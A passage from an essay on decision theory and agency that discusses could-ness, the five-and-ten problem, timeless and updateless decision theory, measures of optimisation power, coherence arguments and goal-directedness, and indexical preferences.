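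Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) bases its answer on early planning programs. Such a program has a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions that lead from one state to another. It marks a state as reachable if some series of actions would lead there, and it stops when it has marked the goal. If its actions include driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. It has to treat its basic actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search through.

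Yudkowsky suggests that human brains do something similar, and that such a mark feels from the inside like "I could do that", which is short for "I could reach this state by doing that, if I wanted to". A person at the edge of a cliff can then truthfully say that he could jump, even if the laws of physics and the state of his brain make it impossible that he will. He is describing where a jump would lead, while the impossibility concerns what he will choose.

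In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), the computer scientist John McCarthy states the idea in a logical language. He writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if an agent does a in situation s. In his example, a greedy man called John has one action that leads to a fortune of $2 million and another that leads to $1 million. This part of the theory doesn't imply which action John takes, so both branches are open. McCarthy then adds a rule that an agent does whatever leads to the situation it prefers. Because John is greedy, the rule implies that he takes the $2 million. The whole theory is deterministic, but deriving John's action requires comparing its result with that of the action he doesn't take.

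These branches are only partial timelines. McCarthy points out that the situations an agent compares are rough approximations in a theory it uses, not full states of the world. John doesn't need to know what the weather in Peru would have been if he had settled for $1 million.

On this account, whether something chooses depends on how it works inside. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares the results of its possible moves is choosing, while one that looks up each position in a stored table can make the same moves without choosing. McCarthy thinks frogs are probably like the second program, and he proposes a test for apes. An ape moves a lever that knocks a prize to the left or the right, and six adjustable baffles then deflect it to the ape or to a rival. If the ape learns on 32 of the 64 baffle settings and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is probably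 working out where the prize will go.

Gary Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, imagines an agent in a simulated world, with fruit on one side of it and a cliff on the other. The program determines in advance that the agent will go to the fruit. Drescher argues that this doesn't show that choosing is unreal, just as a predetermined total doesn't show that nobody added up the column of numbers. The agent never steps off the cliff, partly because it considered what would happen if it did.

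### Is a reachable option one that the agent can take?

Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody can choose freely in a deterministic world, object that marking a place as reachable in a plan isn't the same as being able to reach it. A prisoner who doesn't know his door is locked may mark the corridor as reachable, but he can't get there. The computational account can deal with this case, since the prisoner's mark is wrong because pushing the door would not take him to the corridor.

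A man who is terrified of spiders is a harder case. If he chose to pick one up, he would succeed, because his hands work. But he can't bring himself to choose it, and most of us would say he can't pick one up. Incompatibilists think that in a deterministic world everyone is in the same position with every act they don't perform, because given the exact past and the laws of nature, they could not have chosen it.

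One reply is that, even if determinism is true, this man differs in an important way from a hiker who keeps back from a cliff, because only the hiker's behaviour depends on comparing consequences. If a child were drowning in deep water below, the hiker would jump. The man wouldn't touch the spider even to save a child's life.

McCarthy's reply is more modest. He calls his theory "simple" because it covers only the comparison of consequences, and he says that praise and blame require more. An incompatibilist could accept all of it and still deny that anyone deserves punishment. This omission matters less for decision theory, because the expected utility of repairing the machine is 83 whether or not the owner would deserve blame for neglecting it. The calculation is useful as long as what she does depends on it.

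### Does a world without time contain possibilities?

Ismael, in *On Whether the Atemporal Conception of the World Is Also Amodal* (2015), asks whether a description of the world that has no present also excludes modal facts, such as what could or must happen. She grants the fatalist that a description of the block from outside lists only what happens, but argues that possibilities return, just as past and future do, when we describe the world from the position of someone inside it.

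Ismael's model is a robot that the physicist James Hartle invented in 2005. The robot keeps its latest picture of its surroundings in one register and older pictures in others, and it uses them all to decide what to do. At each moment it has records of some events and can still affect others, which gives it a past and a future. Ismael adds an autobiographical memory and the ability to reflect on it, so the robot can distinguish what it knows from what is the case, and what it does from what merely happens. The first distinction gives it a sense of what "might" be the case as far as it knows, which it narrows down by observing. The second gives it a sense of what it "could" bring about, which it narrows down by deciding.

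Ismael insists these possibilities are real. Whether a shop is nearby depends on where you are standing, but you can still be wrong about it. In the same way, what someone can do depends on her position in the history, and she can misjudge it, as the prisoner did. Ismael's view therefore gives the reachability account a standard it needs for judging whether the marks are correct.

It is less clear where that standard comes from. Ismael answers that people, including scientists, find regularities in what actually happens and use them both to predict what will happen and to work out what would happen if someone intervened. In her view, the block itself contains only particular facts. Philosophers who think that laws of nature are more than regularities would say that the block already contains possibilities. Belnap would put them in the branches of his tree.

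Ismael also considers a comparison with Anna Karenina, who seems to waver beside the railway track although every reader of the novel knows she will jump. Ismael rejects the fatalist's conclusion that we are no freer than Anna, but says a proper answer would take more than this paper. The alien author's world suggests part of that answer. A real person's thoughts help to cause what the person does next, whereas Anna jumps because Tolstoy wrote that she does, and her thoughts on the platform have no influence on him.

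### Can a person predict her own choice?

If a choice is part of the timeline, the person making it should be able to assign it a probability, as she can with tomorrow's weather. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied this, arguing that a person can't assign probabilities to her options while deliberating about them.

One of Levi and Spohn's arguments comes from betting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Now suppose a woman in a café values coffee 20 cents more than tea, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she orders tea. She should pay up to 80 cents for it and then order tea. That price depends only on how much she prefers coffee, so it would be the same even if she had been almost sure, before the offer, that she would order coffee. The price therefore can't measure her credence that she will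 order tea, and Levi and Spohn concluded that she has no such credence.

They also argue that such credences would be useless. An agent chooses between two acts by comparing their expected utilities, and how likely she is to perform either act doesn't affect the comparison. Savage's omelet table, for example, has probabilities for the state of the egg but none for the cook's acts.

Levi also worried about certainty. Suppose she knows that she is rational and that coffee is the rational choice. If she concludes that she will certainly order coffee, tea is no longer a live option for her, so she has nothing left to choose.

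Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce both replied in 2002, and Alan Hájek in 2016. Joyce thought that the betting argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. The ticket changes what the woman has reason to do, so it disturbs the belief it is supposed to measure, but this doesn't show that she has no such belief. He also held that beliefs about one's own decisions are part of how decisions lead to action. These beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling, which explains why they seem unlike a weather forecast. Yang Liu and Huw Price later defended a core of Levi and Spohn's thesis, but traced some of the apparent disagreement to terminology.

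Everyday cases seem to support the critics. A man trying to quit smoking may know that he has given in at nine parties out of ten. That record is useful when he is deciding whether to go to the next one. At the party, with a cigarette in front of him, the record is still evidence, but it would be odd for him to consult it to find out what to do.

The uselessness argument also has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky supposes that a reliable predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of 100 past occasions, so a causal reasoner has a credence of 0.63 that it is full now. Besides the usual options, she can press a button that takes both boxes and places a $100 bet, which returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The bet's expected gain seems to be 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215. But the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both, so she will almost certainly lose her $100. To see this,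 she has to treat her own upcoming choice as evidence about the box. Levi had criticised causal decision theory for needing such self-predictions, but Joyce denied that it needs them.

*Possibility and Could-ness* holds that an agent can only decide by passing through a state in which it doesn't yet know what it will decide. But a chess player who worked out her move last night can go through the analysis again this morning, fully expecting to reach the same answer. She is still choosing, because she would play something else if she found a mistake. Yudkowsky's view allows for this, since an agent that thinks it can guess its decision doesn't know it as a logical fact as long as it admits the slightest chance that further thought will change the answer. Ignorance in the ordinary sense is therefore usual but not necessary, though she can't treat the answer as proved before she has compared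 the moves.

Evidential decision theory makes this requirement exact. It evaluates an act by the probability of each outcome given the act:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

If the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, the probability of any outcome given the act is zero divided by zero, so the act's value is undefined. Giving the act a tiny probability doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a machine that is almost certain to take a bad option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupted its circuits. If it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset. The best option therefore looks bad for a reason unrelated to what it would achieve.

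### Five dollars or ten?

A program that reasons about itself by logical proof faces a sharper form of this problem, called the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it prefers more money. It has its own source code and a full description of the situation.

In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

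This can lead it to take the wrong note. Suppose it searches for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take the $5, I get x" and "if I take the $10, I get y". It stops at the first such proof and takes the note with the higher number. The sensible pair has x = 5 and y = 10. Suppose, however, that the search would reach any proof of the pair x = 5 and y = 0 first. The program can then reason about itself as follows:

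- If there is a proof of this pair, I will find it and take the $5.
- If I take the $5, I get $5, so the first statement is true.
- I then don't take the $10, so the second statement is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
- So if there is a proof of this pair, the pair is true.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A proof of the bad pair therefore exists, and every step of it is correct. The program finds this proof and takes the $5.

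A person who wonders what would happen if she took the $10 imagines a world slightly different from the actual one, in which she takes it, rather than trying to deduce the answer from a complete description of her brain. The program, however, can only use deduction. Its code determines which note it takes, so assuming that it takes the other one contradicts the code, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Until the program deduces its output, it is in a state of logical uncertainty about its own act, and a proof can end that uncertainty too early.

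### Imagining a different output

In timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation and gives that output its own place in a diagram of causes and effects. Every physical process that runs the same computation depends on that output. The agent supposes that the output is "take the $10" and follows the arrows to see what else would be different, without deducing anything from its own code. It does the same for the $5, then returns the output with the higher expected utility. In the diagram, taking the $10 leads to having $10, and no step in the calculation changes that to zero.

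In Newcomb's problem, the player and the predictor's simulation of her both depend on the output of the same computation. If that output is "one box", the simulation takes one box and the player finds the million, so a timeless agent takes one box. Such an agent can still ignore a mere correlation. Suppose people with a certain gene tend both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing lowers everyone's risk of dying from them. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. A naive evidential reasoner avoids gum because chewing would be bad news about her genes. In the timeless diagram, the gene may affect which computation someone runs but not what that computation returns, so the timeless agent chews.

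Yudkowsky admits that the agent still imagines impossible worlds, because a fixed computation has only one output and any other output the agent considers is logically impossible. In his view this is harmless as long as the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. He also concedes that no experiment can directly decide between the causal, evidential and timeless theories, because they differ on what would have resulted from decisions that nobody made.

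Drawing the diagram is the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody knows how to find every copy of a computation in a detailed description of the world. A copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. The diagram should also represent an opponent who might do what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise.

They therefore also describe a version of updateless decision theory that goes back to using proofs instead of a diagram, but searches for them in a different order. It starts with the best outcome and checks each option in turn for a proof that choosing it leads to that outcome. It takes the first option that has such a proof. If no option has one, it moves on to the next best outcome.

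With the two notes, the best outcome is $10, so the program first looks for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $10". Since the $5 note is worth only $5, such a proof can exist only if there is also a proof that the program won't take the $5. But if the program found such a proof, it would take the $5, and arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. The program moves on to "if I take the $10, I get $10", which is easy to prove, and takes the $10. This order protects the program because a misleading proof could only make an option look better than it is, and the program would then take the option it had proved it would not take. In the earlier program, a misleading proof made the $10 look worse, and so helped to make its own conclusion true.

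This solution requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells the program when no proof exists, because an ordinary search might never end. It also works only when the program is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to a trivial program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. There is a proof that this program never outputs "Medium", so there is also a proof that if it outputs "Medium", it earns 3, and the method may recommend "Medium". They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

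Replacing proofs with probabilities would suit a world with chance in it, but an act with probability zero would cause the same trouble as before. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Two years later, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets a program be uncertain about its own output in a principled way, but doesn't by itself establish what would follow if the output were different.

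### Is deciding only finding out?

Some people draw a more radical conclusion from the fixed timeline. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), a post on LessWrong, claims that making a decision is just the experience of learning which possible world is actual. It compares us to passengers in a car who watch the landscape go by and believe they are driving.

A commenter answered that real cars have real steering wheels, and that the people who design them aren't wasting their time. The comparison does seem to fail here, because a car takes the same route if a passenger falls asleep, but not if the driver does. Forecasting the weather is like being a passenger, since the rain arrives whether or not anyone has forecast it, while deciding is like driving, since the act would often be different without the deliberation. The woman in the café does learn that she is in a world where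 she orders coffee, but she learns it by making the decision that leads to the order.

A case in Drescher's talk makes it harder to separate learning from controlling. Suppose the world is deterministic. Given the laws of physics, the state of the world a billion years ago either leads to his right hand being up now or doesn't. If Drescher wants the ancient state to have been of the first kind, he only has to raise his hand. He doesn't claim to change or cause the past, but he holds that he has as much choice about this fact as about his hand. A causal theorist would say that raising the hand merely reveals what the past was like. They disagree about what would have been true if he had kept his hand down. On Drescher's view, the past would have been different, while the causal theorist holds the past constant and lets the act differ from what that past and the laws imply. Drescher acknowledges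 that a convincing case would need a theory of this "would be" relation, which his talk doesn't provide.

The LessWrong post also offers its view as a practical method, which is to list the possible worlds with the utility and probability of each, and to ignore causes and counterfactuals. This works well in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because there is no possible world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million.

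It works less well for a smoking version of the gum problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, fatal cancer. Without the lesion, the risk is 1 per cent. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The post concludes that people who smoke have the higher expected utility. But if nearly all smokers have the lesion and nearly all non-smokers don't, smokers average about 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, and non-smokers about 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Smoking has the higher expected utility only if we give the lesion the same probability whether or not the person smokes. That is reasonable, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion, but it relies on the causal judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

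The post is even less helpful for the absent-minded driver. It lists three possible worlds for him, worth 0, 4 and 1, and says we find out which is actual by watching what he does. But the driver, planning in the bar, needs to choose the probability p of driving on at an exit. The best value is 2/3, and he can find it only by working out what the journey would be worth on average at values of p he will never use.

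## What is optimised when whole timelines are ranked?

The protester of 2009 asked what optimisation could be in a world of finished timelines, and whose problem picking the best one would solve. People use the word "optimisation" to mean a maximum in a ranking, a search that someone carries out, or a system's tendency to reach certain results wherever it starts.

The workshop example contains all of these. The highest-ranked of the eight timelines is "leave, works, run", which is worth 100. That maximum has no date and would exist even if nobody had ever looked for it. The owner can't choose that timeline, because she doesn't control whether the machine lasts the night. She can only choose a policy. Her search for the best one takes place this evening, when she works out that repairing the machine is worth 83 and leaving it alone is worth 65, and phones the mechanic. She also tends to find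 good plans. If the repair had cost 40 instead of 10, it would have been worth only 53, and she would have left the machine alone.

A single fixed timeline can contain the search, since the pencil marks and the phone call are events like any others, but not the maximum, because a timeline is the best only in comparison with others. The tendency concerns what she would have done at other prices, and one evening with one price is only weak evidence of that. A longer timeline with hundreds of such evenings gives better evidence.

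So the owner has a problem, and her search solves it. She is better off than she would have been without the repair, at least if the machine would otherwise have broken, even though nobody moves from a worse timeline to a better one. The ranking determines what would count as a solution, but does not itself solve the problem.

### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how good a result is by a given preference ordering. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

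optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the result, the result scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each extra bit halves that share.

Suppose the owner has the machine repaired, it works, and she runs it, for a utility of 90. Two of the eight timelines are at least that good, so she scores 2 bits. If she had skipped the repair and been lucky, she would have scored 3. To avoid rewarding luck, we can average the score over a plan's possible outcomes, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests. But the repair, followed by the best choice in the morning, averages 1.84 bits, while leaving the machine alone averages 2. Leaving it alone is the worse plan, but it still scores higher because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so going from 30 to 90 adds one bit, the same as going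 from 90 to 100.

Using utilities instead of an ordering creates other difficulties. One formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. Adding a bad enough outcome can therefore bring the score arbitrarily close to zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The post does not arrive at a measure that avoids such problems.

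Yudkowsky's measure also depends on outcomes that never happen. Only one of the owner's eight timelines is actual, but the other seven still affect her score, and how much they affect it depends on the weights we choose. Counting gives every timeline the same weight, which makes her score 2 bits. If we instead weight each timeline by its probability if she tossed a coin for every decision, her score falls to about 1.5 bits. Nothing that happens in the workshop that evening makes one weighting correct.

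Yudkowsky takes the weights to describe what we would expect without an optimiser, so the score measures how surprising the result would then be. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that someone who fully understood an agent would never be surprised by it, and would have to conclude that it wasn't optimising. The reply was that we can always ask how surprising a result would be without an optimiser, even when we know there is one. That seems right, but we still need to know what the weights are. Another commenter observed that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and thought that working out the default chance of getting one in each place was essentially the whole problem.

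A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that there was no optimiser, even though a result that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Convergence from many starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation by how a system evolves, without using a preference ordering. An optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the "basin of attraction", even if something disturbs it on the way. Examples include a ball in a valley and a sealed building site with workers, materials, food and a blueprint, where the workers will rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight.

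Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess of 1, checks which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

(Flint puts every number the computer can store in the basin, which is too generous. If the program starts from −1, it settles on −1.414, and if it starts from 30, its guesses grow without limit.)

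The definition depends on time, since a system has to start somewhere and end up somewhere else. It also depends on how the system would respond to disturbances, most of which never occur. Suppose a second program updates its guess by adding a stored list of steps copied from an earlier run of the first. Left alone, both programs print the same numbers. If someone adds 0.5 to the guess halfway through, the first program recovers, while the second finishes 0.5 too high. A record of one undisturbed run therefore can't show which program is the optimising system.

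In a timeless model, Flint's definition describes a set of timelines that begin differently and end alike. We still need to know which end of each timeline is the beginning, but no moment has to be the present. Optimisation therefore doesn't disappear along with the "now", as the protester thought it would. It would disappear only if we also removed every timeline except the actual one.

Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's formula can give different results for the same case. Under Flint's definition, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, even if nobody wants it there. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the whole system more robust. If a lucky gambler wins once at odds of a million to one, Yudkowsky's formula gives the win about 20 bits because the target was so small. Flint's definition excludes the win because the gambler has no tendency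 to repeat it.

### Is everything optimal by some ranking?

People can rank whole timelines in any way they like, and this freedom leads to a well-known objection, which Rohin Shah sets out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. According to coherence arguments, anyone who fails to maximise expected utility follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. Some writers on AI had concluded from these arguments that a very intelligent machine would have to pursue goals, but Shah argues that this doesn't follow.

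Shah's construction works for any agent. After any history h, an action gets a utility of 1 if the agent would take it and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that behaved differently would score less. The agent therefore perfectly maximises this utility function, even if it is a robot that only twitches, or one that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

The same trick works in the workshop. Suppose the owner pays for the repair and then scraps the machine whatever its condition, which earns her 20 on average. If we assign 1 to the timelines in which she repairs and scraps, and 0 to all others, no policy can score higher than hers.

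*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits the point to Shah, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, and notes that it applies even to an "agent" that does nothing. Xu and Rivera observe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when it is applied to whole histories.

The objection is correct, but it only defeats one use of the ranking. We learn nothing about an agent from the claim that it maximises some utility function over timelines. We do learn a good deal from a claim that names the function, such as "this policy maximises the owner's income", which may be false. The owner also can't use Shah's function to decide what to do, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what she will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes an agent's goals by a utility function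 on whole trajectories. The difficult question, which it treats as empirical, is how to predict the function that an AI system will in effect maximise from how its developers trained it.

### Which utility functions to allow

Shah notes that the theory has more content if utilities attach to momentary states, but that such utilities can't capture everything we care about. For example, they can't express that a driver should fill up at exactly one station.

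A milder restriction still ranks whole timelines but limits which of their features may count. Suppose a tourist pays for a cable car up a mountain and pays again to come down. She ends up where she started with less money, but if she wanted to see the view, nobody has cheated her. To call the trip a mistake, we would have to know that she cares only about where she ends up and how much money she has left. Coherence arguments don't provide such knowledge, though they are useful once we have some.

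A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a purely formal restriction that would rule out any utility function which, at some moment, assigns the same utility to every possible continuation. This excludes a function that depends only on what happens before Friday, but not Shah's, because at every moment the agent can still lose a point by departing from its usual behaviour.

Simplicity is a better test. Yudkowsky's criterion is that we should describe something as having preferences only if this shortens our description of what it does. He imagines 30 coin tosses with a random-looking result. Claiming that a mind wanted exactly that sequence doesn't shorten the description, because we would have to list all 30 results to say what it wanted. Shah's function fails for the same reason, since it is a complete list of the agent's behaviour. "She maximises her income" passes,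 because those four words let us predict what the owner will do at any price the mechanic might quote. A short description isn't enough, though. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads is no improvement on saying that it always does.

Under this criterion, whether something counts as optimising depends partly on what an observer finds useful, and Yudkowsky accepts that. A mind that could calculate what every neuron will do might not need to describe humans as wanting anything.

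Whether coherence pushes machines towards having goals is a separate dispute. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that it does, contrary to Shah. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, nonetheless accepts Shah's formal point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rank that history above all others (*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*).

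### Measuring how far an agent pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of useful description into a number. In its simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

To measure how far the mouse pursues the cheese, we first need a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. Real mice make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success. For each level, they take the behaviour that is otherwise as random as possible, and they keep whichever of these predictions fits the mouse best. The score is the average of

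log P(choice, if it pursues the goal) − log P(choice, if it picks at random)

For this mouse, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that never goes wrong scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that picks at random scores 0, and so does any agent whose choices can't affect the goal. Doubling all the utilities changes nothing. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "cheese" predicts its behaviour perfectly. The paper mentions that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.)

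A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for the goal of finding cheese. But if we allow turning left as a goal, the mouse scores 0.69 for that goal. The measure is therefore non-trivial only because someone has decided that the goal must concern the cheese. It does improve on Shah's construction in one respect, since a mouse that chooses at random scores 0 whatever goal we propose.

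Tom Everitt and colleagues use a different measure for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They give the model a task, estimate its relevant abilities separately, and calculate

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tower of blocks. If random stacking would reach 10 centimetres, the model is capable of reaching 50, and it builds 40, it scores (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best. The score isn't trivial, because the researchers set the goal in advance instead of looking for one that fits what the model did.

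Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical counterexamples is a corridor without cheese, where every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues can answer this objection because their measure gives a score of 0 when the agent can't affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection concerns how finely we describe the goal. The mouse takes the same path down the corridor whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when two mice each have to consider what the other will do.

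Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour alone does not determine the goal. But once we specify the goal and the random baseline, anyone who observes enough runs will get the same score of 0.19.

Experiments could narrow the choice down, for example by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and if the agent is a perfect maximiser that copes with all of them. Those are strong assumptions, and the paper cites a proof that we can infer much less when the agent has a wrong picture of its surroundings. Like Flint's disturbances, each new environment turns some of the agent's hypothetical behaviour into actual behaviour.

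### Preferences with a date and preferences with a "now"

The patient who hopes that it is Wednesday and his operation is over has a preference that no ranking of timelines can express. Arthur Prior raised this problem in 1959. Someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" after a painful experience is relieved that it is over, not that it ended on 15 June. She could have known the date in advance, and knowing it would have given her no relief.

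A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is even harder for the timeless view. A man wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. He hopes he had the ten hours. But a ranking of timelines by total pain puts the one-hour timeline far ahead, and he would have chosen that timeline himself if he had been given the choice last week.

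Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, gives a precise account of how preferences over eternal and indexical propositions are related. An indexical proposition, such as "I get $100 in a week", depends on when someone considers it, while an eternal one, such as "I get $100 on 8 November", does not. Spohn argues that neither kind of preference is more basic. Some preferences are tied to a fixed date, such as wanting to file a tax return by its deadline, and others to the present, such as wanting to have a medicine one depends on from now on.

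We can translate between the two as long as we know the date. In an example Spohn borrows from the philosopher John Perry, a man who wants to attend a noon meeting gets up from his desk only when he realises that it is noon now. His preference could come directly from a ranking of timelines, and the only indexical thing he needs is the belief that it is now noon.

When we don't know the date, Spohn has us take an average. Suppose $100 in seven days has a utility of 10 for a woman, and $100 in six days has a utility of 11. If she can't remember whether today is 1 or 2 November, and gives each a credence of 1/2, the utility of $100 on 8 November is

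1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 11 = 10.5

(This assumes that the payment itself gives no clue to the date.) When she sees a calendar and learns that it is the 2nd, the figure rises to 11. Her feelings about waiting six days or seven have not changed, and neither has the timeline that contains the payment, so a fixed ranking of timelines cannot represent the rise.

### Discounting

The woman's impatience is an example of time discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the further away they are. In the standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson published in 1937, the value of a stream of benefits is a weighted sum:

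U = d(0) × u(c₀) + d(1) × u(c₁) + d(2) × u(c₂) + …

Here u(c₁) is the utility of what the person gets one period from now, and d(1) is the weight for that delay. The weights depend on distance from the present, so the formula appears to need a "now". Whether it does depends on how the weights decline as the delay grows.

Suppose someone can have $100 in ten days or $110 in eleven days, and her utility equals the amount of money. If each day's delay reduces the value by 5 per cent, the later payment is worth 0.95 × 110 = $104.50 when the earlier one arrives. She therefore prefers to wait, and she will still prefer to wait ten days from now, because each passing day multiplies the value of every remaining payment by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. She would make the same choices if we replaced her impatience with one fixed ranking of timelines in which earlier dates count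 for more.

Suppose she instead divides each sum by one plus the number of days she must wait. Today the payments are worth 100/11 = $9.09 and 110/12 = $9.17, so she prefers to wait. In ten days they will be worth $100 and 110/2 = $55, and she will take the $100. No single ranking of timelines produces both choices. Spohn explains that only exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate, rules out such reversals, and he offers a new argument for it that starts from uncertainty about the date.

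Even an exponential discounter has feelings that don't match his fixed ranking of timelines. If earlier dates always count for more, an hour of pain on Monday is worse than an hour on Wednesday. By that ranking, a man on Tuesday should hope that his pain comes on Wednesday, but nearly everyone would hope that it had already happened on Monday. The ranking can guide his decisions because they affect only the future, but it can't account for his relief that the pain is over.

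We can express the relief by ranking centred worlds instead of timelines. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time. The patient can then prefer his timeline with the mark on Wednesday. But he can only influence which timeline is actual, not where the mark falls, so a preference about the mark alone doesn't help him decide what to do.

### "Me" and my copy

Preferences about oneself guide action, but copying makes them hard to express in a ranking of timelines. Dai's vaccine game in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* avoids this difficulty. An original and a copy want at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works. Button A gives vaccine A and button B gives vaccine B, while button C gives A to the original and B to the copy. Both should press C, so that they receive different vaccines. Their goal doesn't mention "me", so a ranking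 of timelines expresses it completely.

Suppose instead that a woman cares only about her own money. Tonight someone will copy her in her sleep, and the two women will wake in rooms 1 and 2, each with her room number on the wall. The woman in room 1 can give up $10, and the woman in room 2 then gets $100. Before she falls asleep, she regards herself as equally likely to wake in either room, so she wants whoever wakes in room 1 to accept:

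1/2 × (−10) + 1/2 × 100 = $45

In the morning, the woman in room 1 knows which room she is in and keeps her $10. She would still say, as she would have the night before, that she wants money for herself, but "herself" no longer includes the woman in room 2.

Updateless decision theory can't represent values like hers. Every copy of the agent uses the same utility function over execution histories, and a history records what the woman in each room receives, but not which of them is "me". The function can add up both women's money, in which case the woman in room 1 pays, or it can favour a particular room, but it can't favour whichever woman is using it.

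Dai came to see this as an unsolved problem. In 2023 he wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would, on reflection, want its later selves to have different ones. The woman, for example, would choose before going to sleep to make her successors care about each other. According to Dai, updateless decision theory avoids the problem only because its type of utility function assumes that the agent has no indexical values. Humans seem to have them, and Dai did not know what humans should do.

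The woman in room 1 could adopt the impartial ranking, as some defenders of the theory might advise. She would then hand over her $10, and the two women's joint winnings would be $90 higher. But that would solve a problem only for someone who cares about both women, which she does not.

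## What can someone who knows the whole world still be uncertain about?

The woman in room 1 knows which copy she is because of the number on her wall. Without it, she could have a complete record of the night and still not know whether she is the one who can give up $10 or the one who stands to receive $100. In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the commenter who tied expectation to a present state and its possible futures denied that such a record would be complete. If someone described a world state A and added "but I'm not sure where I am in A", the commenter would call the description unfinished. The standard theory would supposedly work again if every agent had to know which thing in the world it is.

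Another reader called that a refusal to answer. If we ran a person's mind on a computer and erased its memories, it wouldn't know where it was, and a rule that it ought to know wouldn't help it.

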